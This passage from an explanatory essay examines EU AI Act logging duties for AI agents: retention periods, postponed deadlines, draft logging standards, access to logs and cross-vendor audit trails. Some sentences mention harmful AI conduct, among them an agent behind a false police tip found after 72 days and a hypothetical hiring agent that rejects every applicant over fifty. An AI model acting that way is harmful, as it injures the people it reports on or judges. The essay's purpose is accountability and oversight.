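The last row is the most awkward for general-purpose agents. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. An employer could therefore become responsible for the logging design of an agent it didn't build. The original vendor must normally help with information and technical access, unless it clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. A line in the vendor's terms such as "not for use in hiring" could therefore leave the employer responsible for logging without the information or access it needs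 to comply.

Some of the most useful records also belong to companies that the duty doesn't cover. A firm that only supplies a general-purpose model has separate obligations under the Act, but Article 12 doesn't apply to the model. C's payment server, which had the only direct record of the two kettle payments, is ordinary software, so Article 12 wouldn't require C to log anything even if the refund agent were high-risk.

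Article 25 might help, because it also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with companies that supply its tools, services or components. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. That could include C's payment records and a shared operation identifier, though the Act doesn't mention either. Suppliers of free and open-source tools and components are exempt, except for suppliers of general-purpose models.

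### How long companies must keep the logs

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs that are under their control. The retention period must suit the system's purpose and be at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires of them.

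If an employer uses an agent that runs entirely on a vendor's servers, the vendor may hold almost all the logs. Because deployers must keep only the logs "under their control", the employer could comply while keeping very few, and would need the vendor's cooperation to investigate a complaint.

Six months can also be too short. Suppose an agent rejects a job applicant in January, and in September she learns that it rejected every applicant over fifty. Both companies might lawfully have deleted the January logs by then. Anthropic found the false police tip after 72 days, which would have been within the limit.

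### The new dates

The logging duty was due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to the amendment, the dates were moved because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were not in place on time.

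If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the logging duty applies only after a significant change to the system's design. Selling new units of the same type and model does not trigger the duty. This exception suits a fixed product better than an agent whose vendor changes its model and tools every few months, and vendors will probably argue about which updates are significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

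### What the supporting standards define

Companies can comply with the Act without using any particular standard, but if a system conforms to a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding requirements. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the EU has requested and listed in its Official Journal.

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management. The logging standards were still in development.

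Two standards that cover AI logging are in development. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO and IEC provide the international technical specification, and the European bodies build on it and connect it to the Act. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026. The European standard, *prEN 18229-1* from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), went out for comment on 28 May. CEN lists its publication date as 30 May 2027. If CEN keeps to that date, providers will have about six months to apply the standard before the first duties begin.

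Neither draft is an event vocabulary in Caliper's sense. The European draft defines an event as a "change of states of any type" or a change in a set of circumstances. Its examples include a new temperature reading, a device switching off and a change in processor use. An expected change that doesn't happen also counts, so an approval that never arrived could be an event. Almost anything else could be one too, and the provider decides how much traceability its system needs.

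The draft then groups the events to log by the reason for logging them, such as analysing hazards or monitoring a product after sale. A payment could fit several of these categories, and two vendors could reasonably choose different ones. The draft is more specific about retention. If a possible harm is irreversible, the logs must last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which could be well over six months.

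ISO/IEC 24970 comes closer to defining event types. The November 2025 version, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), lists occasions for logging, including software errors, unusual inputs, user requests and their outcomes, suspected attacks, and human interventions. These categories are useful, but "user request outcome" doesn't distinguish between a refund that B requested and one that C paid. A log entry can contain a time, a source, an event code, the data and a severity level. The provider has to document its own data structures, and the information model in the annex is only an example.

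*EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the drafts by the German technology association VDE, confirms that the international standard imposes no fixed schema. It also lists the required error details, including the failed operation, any retries and any fallback. This requirement would have helped in the kettle case because B would have had to record the time-out and the second attempt, though each vendor could still describe them in its own words.

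*Agent Audit Trail* and several other proposed formats are described as helping with Article 12, but following one doesn't give a system the presumption of conformity.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough for Article 12 when people and AI systems share high-risk work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, delegation or poor oversight. Such failures are a good reason to log more, but it is less clear that the law requires it. Under CEN's draft, traceability in Article 12 means being able to verify from the logs that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A hiring agent's log could arguably pass that test without showing whether a manager read the agent's ranking before approving it.

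In the United States, NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to encourage voluntary, industry-led standards. NIST isn't a regulator, so this work can't create a duty like the one in Article 12.

### Who can obtain the logs

A common log format helps auditors only if they can get the logs, and the EU AI Act gives access rights mainly to public bodies. Under Article 21, a national authority can make a reasoned request for the logs that a provider controls.

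The July amendment made the Commission's AI Office the supervisor of most systems whose provider also makes the underlying general-purpose model. The office can demand information, inspect business premises, copy records, appoint outside auditors and order a company to explain its system. It can also order a company to retain any data the office needs to assess compliance. Such an order could prevent logs from being deleted after six months, but only if the office learns of the problem in time.

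These powers are divided among authorities, so an incident involving several companies can fall under more than one. Suppose one firm makes both a hiring agent and its underlying model, and an unrelated employer uses the agent. The AI Office supervises the firm, while a national authority supervises the employer. If the firm had used another company's model, a national authority would normally supervise the firm too. The AI Act requires the authorities to cooperate, but it doesn't require the companies' records to share an identifier.

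Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality agencies, can obtain documents through the national authority in a "machine-readable format". This makes the files easier to parse but doesn't establish what each company's terms mean.

The Act gives private auditors no general right to the logs. The customer with the kettle could use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, to request her own personal data from each company that decides how that data is used. To check three hundred customers' refunds, the shop would need access rights in its contracts. An investigation by the AI Office might not help the shop either, because the office may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the Act.

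Under the amendment, companies can now be fined for failing to cooperate or to make the written agreements that Article 25 requires. This gives the provider of a high-risk system a stronger argument when it asks a reluctant supplier for records.

### Joining records without exposing everything

Three complete logs would give the shop's auditor far more information than the auditor needs. They might include other customers' messages, B's system prompt and the exact limits in its fraud checks. Data protection law still applies to logs that the AI Act requires, so a company can't justify sending everything just because it's for an audit.

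The companies could instead disclose records in stages. A, B and C would agree on a secret key for the audit and use it to replace every operation identifier with a keyed hash. Each would send the auditor only the hashes, times, amounts and outcomes. The auditor could see that one operation had a single delegation and two payments without learning who the customer was. The auditor would then request the full records for that operation alone.

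This works only if the vendors shared an operation identifier. Privacy measures can also break the link. If A protects the customer by deleting order numbers from its log and C does so by replacing them with random codes, nobody can match their records. Companies that remove identifying details should keep a separate, well-protected table that can restore the link for a particular case.

Trade secrets need a different solution. An auditor could examine B's fraud rules on B's premises and report only whether the refund complied with them. ISO/IEC's draft, as VDE summarises it, allows third-party access only if the recipient has permission and can guarantee confidentiality, secure storage and eventual deletion. Someone also has to decide whether a claimed secret is genuine. When a company under investigation wants to see the AI Office's file and the parties disagree about business secrets,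 the office can set the terms of access. In a private audit, the contract would have to name someone to settle such disputes, or B could withhold an embarrassing record by calling it confidential.

### Whether the law should fix the vocabulary

The best argument for one compulsory vocabulary is that the company under audit now decides what an auditor can check. Nian and colleagues showed that a rule is undecidable if the log lacks a field the rule depends on, and under Article 12, providers choose most of those fields. Voluntary agreement has a poor record in education, where vendors left optional fields empty and buyers rarely insisted that they fill them. A legal requirement would also reach companies like C, which gain little from supporting somebody else's audit.

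Healthcare suggests that official bodies can define events more precisely when the activity is narrow. ISO's *Health informatics* (2026), a draft standard for audit trails, calls for a record whenever someone reads, creates, updates or archives data in an electronic health record. Each record must identify the user, the patient, the action and the exact time. But the standard covers only four main actions on one kind of object, while an agent with access to a command line can do thousands of things.

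The main argument against a compulsory vocabulary for all agents is that it could fix terms too early. ISO/IEC's draft warns that developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and that the answer may change. OpenTelemetry has already renamed several of its AI attributes. If a law had fixed the old names, vendors would have had to keep using them or maintain two sets. A closed list can also produce false records, as it did with Open edX's Graded events.

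It also matters who would write the list. The definitions in a compulsory vocabulary could determine which failures become visible, so vendors would have a strong interest in influencing them. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the European Commission for more openness in how EU standards for AI are developed, according to *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

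The law could instead specify the questions that companies must be able to answer from their records. For instance, a company might have to state, for any order, every payment its agent attempted, the outcome, who authorised it and which version of the rules applied. An inspector could place twenty test orders, cause a time-out in some of them, and check the company's answers. Vendors could still change their internal names freely.

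But the questions need defined terms too. The law would have to specify whether "refund" means a request, an attempt or a completed payment, and the companies would still need a shared operation identifier. The companies would also be translating their own logs to produce the answers, so an auditor would need the original records to check them.

It would probably be better to mandate the questions, the definitions of their terms, and a shared operation identifier, and leave the rest to voluntary profiles. Vendors could keep their own labels if they published a mapping to the legal terms. A full mandatory vocabulary makes more sense for activities with few, stable actions, such as payments or access to patient records.

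EU legislators are moving away from compulsory formats. The July amendment removed the Commission's power to impose a template for providers' post-market monitoring plans, partly to give providers more flexibility. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first logging duties apply. It could use that template to ask providers which questions they can answer from their logs and how they would match their records with their suppliers'.
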